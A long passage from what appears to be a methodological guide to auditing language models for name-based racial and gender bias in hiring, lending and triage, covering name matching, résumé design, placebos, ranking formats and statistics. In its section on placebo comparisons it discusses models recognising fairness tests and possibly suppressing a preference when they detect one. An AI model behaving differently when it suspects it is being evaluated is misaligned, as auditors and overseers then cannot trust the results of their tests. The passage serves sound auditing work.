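The ratings come from people, and a model may have learned different associations. The auditor should therefore ask the model that will make the decisions what race, class, age and origin it infers from each name. The auditor should write the name as it appears in the application and repeat the question to see how stable the answers are. The auditor should ask in a separate session, because a model that has just answered questions about race may treat the next request as a test of bias. The question should also require an answer, because a model that declines to guess may still have an association, as the Chilean surnames showed.

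Without this check, a null result is hard to interpret. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that they didn't measure how their models perceived the names, so a small gap could mean either that race made little difference or that the models recognised it only weakly.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, used an embedding model to choose the names. Törnberg took common first names from Rosenman and colleagues' data and measured how close each was to phrases such as "Black American community". For each of five groups, the final list contained the 20 men's and 20 women's names that were closest to that group's phrases relative to any other group's. These names are strong signals for the embedding model, but the 19 models in the audit may associate them with groups differently. The method also doesn't ensure that the lists are similar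 in class, age or rarity.

### Matching the lists

The auditor can now match the names on perceived class, perceived age, frequency and number of tokens, ideally within limits set in advance. For example, the two names in a pair might have to differ by no more than three years in perceived age and a factor of two in frequency, and have the same number of tokens in the audited model's tokenizer.

Matching names in pairs is stricter than matching the averages of two lists. If every name on one list suggests an age of 35, and half the names on another suggest 25 and half suggest 45, the average age is the same, but a model that prefers mid-career applicants would treat the two lists differently.

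The table shows a draft list for an imaginary audit, with perceived ages from Johfre. Johfre found the eight names in the first four rows to be among the strongest signals of race for their gender and perceived age.

| Black-associated name | Perceived age | White-associated name | Perceived age | Difference |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| DaQuan | 23.9 | Hunter | 24.6 | 0.7 |
| Jamal | 30.1 | Jake | 32.8 | 2.7 |
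| Latoya | 35.1 | Molly | 36.3 | 1.2 |
| Tanisha | 27.2 | Claire | 42.9 | 15.7 |
| *Tanisha* | *27.2* | *Chelsey (replaces Claire)* | *28.2* | *1.0* |

Tanisha and Claire fail the age check because Claire sounds almost 16 years older, even though both names signal race clearly. With matching surnames, more than 95 percent of Gaddis's respondents thought Tanisha was Black and more than 97 percent thought Claire was White.

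Hannah and Chelsey each have a perceived age within a year of Tanisha's. However, Hannah was one of the names that Johfre's participants most associated with college-educated parents, while Gaddis gives Tanisha as an example of a name that less-educated mothers choose. Chelsey is therefore the safer replacement. Using it reduces the difference in average perceived age between the two groups from 5.1 years to 1.4.

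The auditor still has to check the names' frequency and tokenization. If the model's tokenizer keeps Chelsey whole but splits Tanisha, the new pair fails too. Names on the draft list also differ in the social class they signal. Gaddis lists Jake among the names chosen by better-educated White mothers, whereas few of the mothers who named a son DaQuan had been to college.

The ratings are uncertain. With 36 raters and a standard deviation of 12 years, both typical of Johfre's data, the standard error of a name's average age is 2 years. A name that seems to match perfectly may do so partly by luck, and will then match less well when other people rate it. A careful auditor therefore has new raters check the final list.

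### Varying class within race

Matched lists measure the gap at one level of class. To test whether the gap depends on class, as it did for the invented Model B, the auditor needs higher- and lower-class names within each race. The auditor can use Gaddis's pair DaQuan and Jabari, which match on race but not on mothers' education. Among White-associated names, Gaddis's examples are Claire, Jake and Abigail for better-educated mothers and Cheyanne, Irvin and Jordy for less-educated ones.

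With names of both kinds in both groups, the auditor can calculate

interaction = (gap among lower-class names) − (gap among higher-class names).

A result near zero suggests that race and class act separately, as in Model A.

Changing the class of a name also changes how clearly it signals race. Only 56 percent of Gaddis's respondents thought Cheyanne was White, even with a White-associated surname. Across all the surnames he tried, respondents recognised White-associated names given by the least-educated mothers 64.0 percent of the time, and those given by the most-educated mothers 75.7 percent of the time. They recognised Black-associated names more often when less-educated mothers had given them. An auditor who keeps only the most recognisable names will therefore tend to compare lower-class Black-associated names with higher-class White-associated ones. The auditor can check how far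 this has happened in a particular list by asking the model to guess the race each name signals.

### First names or full names

A résumé usually includes a full name, and a matching surname strengthens the racial signal. Gaddis's respondents identified Black-associated first names as Black 75.0 percent of the time without a surname. The rate rose to 82.5 percent with a surname common among Black Americans and fell to 66.5 percent with a White-associated one. A surname can also outweigh the first name. Respondents identified White-associated first names as White 87.3 percent of the time without a surname, but only 17.8 percent of the time with a Hispanic-associated one.

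Few surnames are distinctively Black. Gaddis found that only nine of the 1,000 most common American surnames belong mostly to Black people. Black people make up 90 percent of Americans named Washington but only 53 percent of those named Jackson. An audit that relies on these few surnames has to repeat them often, so any other associations they have will affect many files. Some combinations of first name and surname, such as Michael Jackson, are also a problem because they belong to famous people.

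*Last Name Selection in Audit Studies* (Crabtree and Chykina, 2018) shows that the probability that someone with a given surname belongs to a particular race depends on the racial make-up of the area where they live. An address on the application could therefore strengthen or weaken the surname's racial signal.

Using the same set of surnames for both groups is a reasonable compromise when comparing Black- and White-associated names on résumés. The surnames then can't cause a gap between the groups on their own, although they will weaken the signal for at least one group. First names alone work better for tasks where a model would see only a first name, such as answering a chat message. But leaving out the surname would discard much of the signal for Hispanic-associated names.

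### Strong signals or typical names

Highly distinctive names make it easier to detect whether a model responds to race. Names that signal race more weakly produce a smaller gap between groups, so the auditor needs many more requests to distinguish it from chance.

But most Black Americans don't have such names, so a highly distinctive list is likely to overstate the average effect on real applicants. To estimate that effect and how many applicants it reaches, an auditor can draw names at random in proportion to how common they are within each group, using the data from Rosenman and colleagues or the census. Names such as Anthony would then appear on both groups' lists, as they should, because the model can't tell those applicants apart by first name. The highly distinctive list is still better for finding out whether a problem exists.

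### When no match exists

Of Johfre's 228 names, only Leroy sounded both clearly Black and over 40, and none sounded both clearly Black and over 50. An audit of hiring for senior management therefore can't match its lists on age using first names alone. Johfre suggests stating the person's age in some other way. In a résumé, the auditor could give every applicant the same graduation year. Otherwise, the auditor can limit the audit to jobs for which younger applicants are plausible.

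If the names still differ in perceived age, the auditor can estimate the effect of age by comparing older- and younger-sounding names within one racial group, as with rarity. Using that estimate to adjust the gap between racial groups assumes that age has the same effect in both. These comparisons also help the auditor decide which matching requirement to relax. If perceived class affects the model's scores but the number of tokens doesn't, matching on class matters more than matching on tokens.

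The final list limits what the auditor can claim. The eight names in the draft list sound between 24 and 43 years old, and after the replacement none sounds older than 37. A gap in how the model treats the names would be evidence about young applicants with distinctive names. It couldn't show how the model treats a Black applicant called Anthony or one who is 60. Jake and DaQuan also suggest different class backgrounds, so the auditor couldn't call the gap an effect of race with class held equal.

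The auditor should settle on the list of names before seeing any of the model's decisions and publish it with the ratings. Otherwise the auditor can easily keep the names that produced a striking gap and find reasons to drop the others.

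## Preparing the résumés and putting the question to the model

Even with well-matched names, a fault in the résumés or the prompt can create a gap between two groups or hide one. Most of these faults have a known fix. It is harder to decide whether the model should rate candidates, accept or reject them, or rank them side by side, and two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about how much this choice matters.

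### Whether rating and ranking give opposite results

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested whether the format of the question could explain why audits of the same language models had found bias in opposite directions. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, using 1.3 million real GoFundMe campaigns as a guide. Fourteen models were given the appeals under White-, Black-, Hispanic- and Asian-associated names. They rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, or divided $10,000 among several.

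In the ratings, the models scored Black-associated names 0.09 points higher than White-associated names, Hispanic-associated names 0.06 higher and Asian-associated names 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian-associated names came 0.067 positions behind White-associated ones, or about one place lost in every fifteen lists. Hispanic-associated names came 0.044 positions behind, though that could be chance, and Black-associated names did about as well as White-associated ones. The effects are small, but an auditor who used only one format would have been wrong about the direction of the effect in the other.

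The models divided the money differently depending on how obvious the comparison was. The median model gave everyone the same amount every time when the appeals were identical apart from names of different races, but only 2 percent of the time when every name came with a different story. The average gap between White-associated names and names associated with other groups, in either direction, rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concluded that tests with identical files understate the disparities that the same models produce when the comparison is less obvious.

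Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage (judging how urgently patients need care). They divided 40,726 requests among Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. For each field, they used 12 applications that Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues published with *AgentFairBench* (2026), and gave them the same 40 names that Lukk had used. They planned 36 comparisons, covering three fields, three formats and four contrasts. Three contrasts compared Black-, Hispanic- and Asian-associated names with White-associated ones, and the fourth compared women's names with men's.

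None of the 36 differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models rated applications 0.047 points higher under Black-associated names, about half Lukk's figure, and the rankings showed no detectable penalty for any group.

### How a disguised ranking works

If four applications differ only in their names, a model can easily tell what the test is about, and it has no other basis for ranking them. In a disguised ranking, the applications in each list also differ in content. The auditor can learn little about names from a single list, because the White-associated name may be on the best application, so the auditor rotates names and applications through several lists. The table shows the rotation Lukk used.

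| List | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, application 1 | Black, application 2 | Hispanic, application 3 | Asian, application 4 |
| 2 | Black, application 3 | White, application 4 | Asian, application 1 | Hispanic, application 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, application 4 | Asian, application 3 | White, application 2 | Black, application 1 |
| 4 | Asian, application 2 | Hispanic, application 1 | Black, application 4 | White, application 3 |

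Statisticians call this arrangement a Graeco-Latin square. Each group gets each application once and appears in each position once across the four lists. Vohra and Ravikiran used the same kind of rotation with applications at four levels of quality.

If application 1 is the strongest and application 4 the weakest, a model that ranks by quality alone will place every group first, second, third and fourth once each, for an average rank of 2.5. If in list 1 the model instead ranks the Hispanic-associated name, which has the weaker application, above the Black-associated one, the average rank becomes 2.75 for Black-associated names and 2.25 for Hispanic-associated names. The auditor can detect the preference from these averages even though no single list looks like a test of race.

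### Preparing the files

Giving every application every name prevents the most basic fault, giving one group better applications than another. Some auditors, however, avoid showing a model the same text twice in a side-by-side test. In *FAIRE* (2025), the résumés in each ranking come from different originals. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Castleman, Shen and colleagues had models reword a résumé to make an equally qualified pair. Both methods are sound only if the auditor rotates or randomises which group gets which version. With rewording, the auditor must also check that the qualifications haven't changed. Castleman and colleagues read 80 of their pairs and removed four that contained errors.

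Text that stays the same across résumés can also clash with a name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) left names off résumés for jobs in Singapore and varied only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Models could identify the intended ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from these details. A résumé that lists Tamil and volunteering at a temple signals an ethnicity that conflicts with a name like Emily Walsh. The auditor should remove such details before adding names.

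Bertrand and Mullainathan adapted real résumés, but many auditors now have language models write them. Auditors can then produce as many résumés as they need, protect real applicants' privacy and avoid text that the tested model may have seen in training. But models respond to who wrote the text. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, found that models screening cover letters consistently preferred some models' writing, and tended to favour their own, regardless of the candidate's qualifications.

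A model's preference for a résumé's writing style raises all the scores equally if every group gets the same text, but it becomes a confound if one model wrote the résumés for one group and another model wrote the rest. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes a direct check for a model's preference for its own writing, in which the model chooses between its own summary of a candidate and one written by a person.

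Using more than one writer also shows whether a result depends on the writer. Castleman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to create pairs of résumés in which one candidate was clearly better qualified. When the candidates differed by two qualifications, GPT-4o-mini chose the better one in 90 percent of the pairs that Gemini wrote but only 74 percent of those that Claude wrote. On anonymised real résumés from Reddit, the tested models' success rate averaged 9 percentage points lower than on the synthetic ones. Candidates' merits seem harder to judge from real résumés, which might leave more room for a name to influence the decision. If so, synthetic résumés would understate any gap between names.

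The files also need to vary in quality. A candidate who scores 100 can't score higher under a favoured name, so Tan and colleagues gave each synthetic candidate a small weakness, such as slightly too little experience. The same problem arises with candidates the model would reject under any name. Vohra and Ravikiran's applications left room for the yes rate to rise or fall, since it was 56 percent in hiring and lending and 36 percent in triage.

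Pairs with a known better candidate also show whether the model can tell strong candidates from weak ones. In Castleman and colleagues' pairs that differed by a single qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate roughly 90 percent of the time. Llama 3.3 70B did so less than half the time, mostly because it declined to choose. If a model hardly responds to qualifications, equal treatment of names is not much reason to trust it.

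### A version without names

A nameless version of each résumé can show whether a gap comes from a bonus for one group or a penalty for the other. It can also reveal mistakes in the procedure. In Rozado's (2026) *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, 22 models chose between two CVs, one under a man's name and the other under a woman's, and picked the woman 56.9 percent of the time. When Rozado replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B", the models picked Candidate A 52.3 percent of the time.

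The models saw no names, but several picked the CV labelled A more often, which produced what looks like a slight preference for men. When Rozado alternated the labels between the men's and women's CVs, the difference disappeared.

Leaving information out of a résumé can also affect the result. Tan and colleagues compared résumés with and without a section on languages and interests. Across 18 models, including the section moved the average win rate about 10 percentage points away from 50%, while the win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by only about 6.5 points. An auditor who compared only one group with the version lacking the section would have drawn the wrong conclusion, as with the nameless files in the Chilean study. The main comparison should therefore be between named groups, with the nameless version as a supplement.

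### Placebo comparisons and recognition of the test

Vohra and Ravikiran's models ranked applications equally whenever they differed only in names associated with different races. This result alone could mean that the models detected a test of racial bias and suppressed a preference. The researchers therefore included a placebo comparison, in which the four names shared a race and gender and the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models ranked all of these applications equally too, so the ties were not a special response to race.

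Lukk had used a different control, in which appeals were identical except for the cause of the person's hardship. The models almost never split the money equally, and Lukk took this as a sign that equal splitting was specific to race and gender. But someone who was laid off may seem to deserve more help than someone who quit, whereas a hobby is no reason to rank one applicant above another. The hobby comparison is therefore the better placebo, and it fits a simpler explanation Lukk also considered, that models treat applications equally when nothing relevant distinguishes them.

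Models usually recognise these tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to answer in their own words, the models described 89 percent of the lists that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood as tests of fairness or bias, the same share as for lists that differed only in race. Because recognition and identical content occurred together, they could not tell whether recognition contributed to the ties.

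The measured rate of recognition also depends heavily on how the question is asked. When the researchers included a fairness test among multiple-choice answers, the models chose it for 70 percent of the disguised lists, but also for 74 percent of the disguised placebo lists, which contained no racial or gender contrast. When the models answered in their own words, they identified only 2 percent of the disguised lists and 5 percent of the disguised placebos as fairness tests. The multiple-choice question seems to have suggested the answer. The researchers asked both versions after the decision and in a new session, so neither shows what influenced the models during the ranking.

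*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) provides more evidence that an obvious test can change the result. Prompts that more clearly resembled a test of gender bias changed how the models' answers split between the genders. Showing applications one at a time or in disguised lists reduces this risk.

The auditor can also use the disguised placebo lists to measure the gap that the method itself produces, because all four names come from the same race and gender and are sorted into arbitrary groups. None of Lukk's seven kinds of list was a placebo of this sort. The $121 gap is the average size of the differences, ignoring their direction, so random variation can only increase it, and there is very little random variation when models split the money equally. Some of the rise from $36 to $121 may therefore be noise.

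Morla and colleagues caught a related mistake in their own work. In an early draft, they scored a file under names from six groups and measured the difference between the highest and lowest scores. It was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of an identical file, and they read this as substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random scores are further apart on average than two random scores, by a factor of about 2.25 if the scores follow a bell curve. Almost all of the apparent disparity came from comparing six scores with two. The right comparison is with the spread across six runs of an identical file.

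### Planted disparities and what the study could miss

A placebo comparison catches false positives. To test whether an audit could miss a real disparity, researchers can add disparities of known size and check whether the analysis recovers them, as Vohra and Ravikiran did with the triage rankings.

| Planted disparity | Recovered disparity | 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
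| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but the analysis could distinguish only the two largest from zero, and the disparities Lukk reported are smaller than those two. Planting disparities in the rankings also tests only the sample size and the statistics. It can't show whether a slight preference in the model would have reversed the order of two applications of clearly different quality.

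The ranking test could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage. Lukk found a penalty of 0.067 positions for Asian-associated names, so the study could have missed a penalty of that size in either field, and even one three times as large in triage. The ratings were more precise, and Vohra and Ravikiran could exclude an advantage as large as Lukk's in all three fields.

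Their first ranking estimate for hiring was imprecise, so they added 600 lists per model. An equivalence test on the larger sample bounded any difference at 0.052 positions. But that test compared Black-associated names with White-associated ones, whereas Lukk's ranking penalty fell on Asian-associated names, so it doesn't directly rule out the effect Lukk found, even in hiring.

Vohra and Ravikiran also gave their five models Lukk's appeals. The rating and ranking results were in the same directions as Lukk's, but both intervals included zero. The reversal may depend on the use of charitable appeals or the way Lukk wrote them, or it may be too small to detect reliably with this many requests.

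### Order and wording

In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 rank positions (interval 0.03 to 0.18). That advantage was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest difference between groups of names, but the data can't establish that position mattered more than the names did.

Position had a much stronger effect when Rozado's models had to choose one of two candidates. They chose the first 63.5 percent of the time. If Rozado had always listed the women first, a model that ignored gender but chose the first candidate at this rate would have seemed to prefer women by 63.5 percent to 36.5, a larger difference than Rozado actually found. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) also found that many models are better at identifying the matching résumé when it appears near the start of the list.

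Rotating the order of the résumés keeps the advantage of being listed first from favouring any group in the audit. The advantage itself remains, so an employer who uses the same prompt will still favour whoever is listed first.

Testing several wordings of the prompt guards against a result that depends on just one. Vohra and Ravikiran tried two rewordings of their hiring instructions, and one seemed to create a penalty of 0.32 standard deviations for Black-associated names. In this side test, however, their schedule had paired those names with weaker applications.

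The schedule assigned names at an interval that shared a common factor with the number of applications, so each application kept getting the same few names. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to −0.01. They then reassigned the names, giving every application equal numbers from each group, and found no effect of wording.

Other studies have also found that results can hold when the prompt is reworded. According to Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, Prasanna Tambe and colleagues changed the prompts in an audit of 11 models, and women and minority candidates still got slightly higher ratings than White men. But wording can change the size of an effect. In a part of Lukk's study that didn't concern race, people whose hardship had an outside cause got $165 more than people who had caused their own. The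 difference rose to $381 when the prompt told the models to consider who was most deserving.

Two prompts can also differ in ways the auditor didn't intend. For example, a request to reason step by step also makes the prompt longer. Morla and colleagues separated the effect of the request from the effect of length by adding a third prompt that was just as long but didn't ask for reasoning.

### Rating, yes-or-no or ranking

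A yes-or-no answer is the closest equivalent to a callback, but it hides any difference too small to change the decision. A rating records smaller differences, and their importance depends on how the employer uses the scores. Tan and colleagues had models score 41 versions of each résumé and shortlisted every version that got the top score. Because all 41 had the same job-relevant content, they should have tied. On average, a group had a version on the shortlist for only about 30 percent of the jobs. If an employer interviews only the top scorers, a difference of a point or two can exclude a candidate.

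A forced choice between two similar candidates can turn a slight preference into a clear majority. In Rozado's head-to-head comparisons, the models chose the candidate with a woman's name 56.9 percent of the time. When the same models rated the CVs separately, those with women's names scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no individual model showed a significant difference after correction.

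Whether the prompt allows ties also matters. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed equal ranks because a model forced to rank identical applications must do so arbitrarily, and position is likely to influence the result. Lukk's prompt did not allow for ties, and Lukk excluded tied answers as invalid. Lukk's models still tied 6.8 percent of the lists that differed only in race, while Vohra and Ravikiran's models tied all of theirs. Permission to tie may explain the difference, but the studies also used different models.

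Lukk found that counting the tied answers barely changed the ranking gap. That doesn't show how the other answers would have turned out if ties had been allowed, and Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that forcing an order may account for part of Lukk's reversal.

An audit works best in the format that the employer's system will use, with at least one other format as a check. Many systems have the model pass its decision to other software through a structured command called a function call. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated their yes-or-no and disguised ranking tests using function calls and again found no detectable gap.

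### A checklist for judging an audit

A reader can put these questions to any published audit:

- Did the groups get the same applications in every part of the study? Side tests deserve the same scrutiny as the main one, and the auditor should report the average quality of each group's files.
- How many different names and files are there? In *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), each run of a model involved 5,400 requests about startup founders, but each origin had only three names per gender, and nobody had checked how people perceived them. Repeating a request 25 times doesn't make up for that.
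- Who wrote the files? If the tested model wrote some of them, or different writers supplied different groups, the gap may reflect writing style.
- How often did the model say yes, and did it prefer better candidates? A yes rate near 0 or 100 percent leaves little room for a gap.
- What did the method find when there was nothing to find? The placebo should use the same number of groups and the same statistic as the main result.
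- What is the smallest disparity the audit could detect? If it is larger than the disparity that would worry the reader, a null result offers little reassurance.
- Did the auditor rotate the order of candidates and try more than one wording? If not, the result may hold for only one version of the prompt.
- Did the prompt allow ties, and how did the auditor count them?
- Could the model easily tell that it was a test? If so, look for a version with single applications or disguised lists.
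- Did the auditor choose the main comparison before seeing the results, and identify anything added later?
- Does the format match the system the reader wants to know about? A model that passes when it scores applicants one at a time may still fail when it has to choose between two.

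## Measuring the gap and its uncertainty

The simplest audit results are pairs of yes-or-no answers. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, each of 24,024 pairs consisted of the same profile under a White-associated name and a Black-associated name. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs. It said yes only to the White-associated name in 953 pairs and only to the Black-associated name in 443. The gap, in favour of White-associated names, is

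(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

To find out whether chance could explain this, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the 1,396 pairs with different answers. If the names made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to favour either candidate, like the toss of a coin. In 1,396 tosses, the number of heads will usually be between about 661 and 735, so 953 is far too many. The test statistic is

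(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186.

The 1 corrects slightly for counts being whole numbers. When there is no real difference, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5 percent of the time.

Using the same profile twice makes the estimate much more precise. The standard error, the typical size of the error in an estimate, is about 0.15 points here. It would have been about 0.26 points if each candidate had a different profile, because differences between the profiles would have added noise.

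McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but each job posting supplied four of them. Gao and colleagues therefore also used a cluster bootstrap. They drew 6,006 postings at random from their 6,006, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the results ranged from 1.82 to 2.43 points. The ordinary formula for paired answers gives the same interval to two decimal places, so grouping the pairs by posting made almost no difference.

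### The names are a sample too

The interval from 1.82 to 2.43 describes how much the gap might change with new postings and the same names. It doesn't account for how the gap might differ with other names. That is enough for a claim about the names on the list, but most auditors want to draw conclusions about Black- and White-associated names in general.

Suppose that a model's yes rate varies from name to name within each racial group, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With *k* names in each group, the standard error due to the choice of names is

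√(3² ÷ k + 3² ÷ k).

The table shows how a further standard error of 0.15 from the files and postings would affect the uncertainty in a gap of 2.12 points.

| Names per group | Standard error from names | 95% interval for the gap |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 1.90 | −1.6 to 5.9 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.2 to 4.0 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 1.2 to 3.0 |

With five names per group, the auditor couldn't even be confident which group the model favours. More postings wouldn't help, because they reduce only the 0.15.

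The usual way to include this uncertainty is a model with random effects for names:

score = file + group + name + chance.

The name term allows each name to have its own effect, and the analysis estimates how much those effects vary beyond what chance would produce. The standard error of the group difference then depends on the number of names as well as the number of files. If every name appears on every file, the auditor can get nearly the same answer more simply by averaging the scores for each name and comparing the two lists of averages, counting each name as one observation.

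Auditors often don't cluster their standard errors by name. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used 20 full names for each combination of race and gender on real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They clustered their standard errors by the original application but not by name, so their confidence intervals are probably too narrow for conclusions about names outside their lists.

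Random effects treat the names as a random draw from a larger set, but auditors choose names because they are distinctive. The result therefore applies at best to other names that would meet the same selection criteria.

An auditor should also recalculate the gap leaving out one name at a time. Suppose a model approves 50 percent of files under each of five White-associated names and four of five Black-associated names, but only 40 percent under the fifth. The gap is 2 percentage points. It disappears when the fifth name is left out, and rises to 2.5 points when any other Black-associated name is left out. The auditor has found a problem with one name, but has little evidence about the rest. That name may belong to a notorious person or have another meaning.

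### Many tests and null results

An auditor who tests fourteen models, none of which responds to names, has about an even chance of getting at least one result that is significant at the 5 percent level. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, so with fourteen models, each result needs p < 0.0036 to count as significant. Two results in Gao and colleagues' audit, with p-values of 0.019 and 0.041, were no longer significant after this correction. The auditor has to count every comparison made, including any left out of the published paper.

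The Bonferroni correction is strict, and real gaps can fail it. Holm's version is slightly more lenient because it applies the full correction only to the smallest p-value, then divides the significance threshold by one fewer test for each p-value after that. Another approach is to limit the expected share of false findings among positive results, as Kline and colleagues did when they identified 23 discriminating companies.

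A short list of names can make it impossible to pass a strict significance threshold. In a permutation test, the auditor shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. To treat the names as a sample, the auditor has to shuffle the labels among whole names. Ten names can form two groups of five in only 252 ways, so even if every White-associated name scores higher than every Black-associated one, the p-value can't be lower than 2 ÷ 252, or about 0.008. That would not be significant after correction for testing fourteen models.

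In an equivalence test, the auditor chooses the largest acceptable gap and checks whether the data rule out a larger one in either direction. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the test passes if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the gap lies within that margin.

Two other models in Gao and colleagues' audit show how this differs from finding no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude 3 Haiku favoured Black-associated names by 0.14 and 0.35 points, and neither gap was statistically significant. Their 90 percent intervals, calculated from the published 95 percent ones, run from about 0.43 points in favour of Black-associated names to 0.15 points against them for GPT-5.4-mini, and from 0.66 to 0.04 points in their favour for Claude 3 Haiku. With a margin of half a point, only GPT-5.4-mini passes, because Claude 3 Haiku's interval extends beyond the margin.

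Even GPT-5.4-mini's passing result applies only to the names tested. If yes rates vary between names by 3 points, as in the invented case, an auditor needs about 50 names per group, which few published lists have, to establish equivalence within one point, even if the estimated gap is exactly zero.

### Cut-offs and the adverse impact ratio

A sensible margin depends on what the employer does with the scores. Suppose a model gives whole-number scores out of 100, takes one point off for a Black-associated name, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70. The deduction changes the outcome only for candidates who would otherwise have scored exactly 70. The gap in interview rates is 5 percentage points if those candidates make up 5 percent of applicants, and zero if there are none.

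The next table assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that one group's average is 0.1 standard deviations lower, a difference that most researchers would call small.

| Favoured group selected | Other group selected | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 88.1% | 1.9 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 46.0% | 4.0 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 8.4% | 1.6 | 0.84 |
| 1% | 0.76% | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The gap in points is largest when the employer selects half the applicants, but the ratio keeps falling as the employer becomes more selective.

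In American employment practice, that ratio is called the adverse impact ratio. It is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is initial evidence of adverse impact, and the employer must then show that the selection method is relevant to the job, as *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains. New York City also requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them independently audited and to publish these ratios.

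The rule's federal status is changing. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. On October 16, the Commission sent the White House a final rule for review that would withdraw the guidelines' interpretive parts, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The withdrawal would not by itself end employers' liability, which comes from the Civil Rights Act. Experts quoted in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advise employers to keep analysing adverse impact.

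The ratio can be a poor summary of an audit. GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes for about 92 percent of the White-associated names and 90 percent of the Black-associated ones, a ratio of 0.98. It passes easily, even though its rejection rate was about a quarter higher for the Black-associated names. A model with the same 2.12-point gap that answered yes for only 10 percent of the White-associated names would have a ratio of 0.79 and fail.

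The ratio is also imprecise when the numbers are small. Gaebler and colleagues first calculated it for the 801 real applicants in their data, of whom 45 percent were Black and 39 percent White. If a model gave its top rating to a quarter of each group, the 95 percent interval for the ratio would run from about 0.77 to 1.30, so an auditor couldn't distinguish equal rates from a failure of the four-fifths rule. In the actual data, GPT-3.5 gave its highest rating to a larger share of Black applicants than of White applicants. With the cut-off one step lower, White applicants did better, and one step below that, the groups were nearly equal.

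Those ratios compared different people, so they could reflect real differences in qualifications. Gaebler and colleagues changed the names on the applications to rule this out. But a ratio from such an experiment can't predict the ratio among an employer's actual applicants, because their résumés differ in more than their names.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *JobFair*, compared the four-fifths rule with a statistical test. They had ten models score 300 real résumés from healthcare, finance and construction, in versions marked "Gender: Male", "Gender: Female" or with no gender. They avoided names because a name could also signal social background or nationality. In permutation tests, seven models ranked the male versions significantly lower in at least one industry after correction for 100 tests, but only four models violated the four-fifths rule.

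How the ratio was calculated partly explains this. The higher-ranked version of each résumé counted as selected, and both counted if they tied. Suppose that out of 100 résumés, 70 tie, the female version ranks higher for 22, and the male version ranks higher for 8. Men are then selected 78 times and women 92, a ratio of 0.85, which passes. McNemar's statistic for 22 against 8 is 5.6, which is significant for a single test.

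Wang and colleagues conclude that the four-fifths rule is not sensitive enough. That is true if the aim is to detect any difference, but the rule sets a minimum size for concern, and a real difference can fall below it. An auditor should report the gap in points with its interval, both groups' selection rates, and the ratio of those rates at the cut-offs an employer might use.

### Averages and spread

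A model can treat two groups differently even when their average outcomes are the same. Wang and colleagues call a difference in average outcomes level bias and a difference in the variance of outcomes spread bias. Suppose two groups have the same average score, but one group's standard deviation is 10 percent larger. A cut-off that selects 10 percent of the less variable group would select about 12 percent of the more variable group. A cut-off that selects 90 percent of the less variable group would select only about 88 percent of the more variable group. The wider spread therefore helps the more variable group in very competitive jobs and hurts it in jobs that most applicants get.

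Wang and colleagues found no significant spread bias in any of the ten models, though they didn't run an equivalence test on the variances. Their test also compares whole groups, so it would miss a model that often changes its decisions about individuals but does so equally for every group.

In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12 percent of the total and twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo. The Black-associated name got the better outcome in 1,421 of these and the White-associated name in 1,382, so the gap was only 0.16 percentage points. Without repeated runs, it is impossible to tell how often the name caused the difference.

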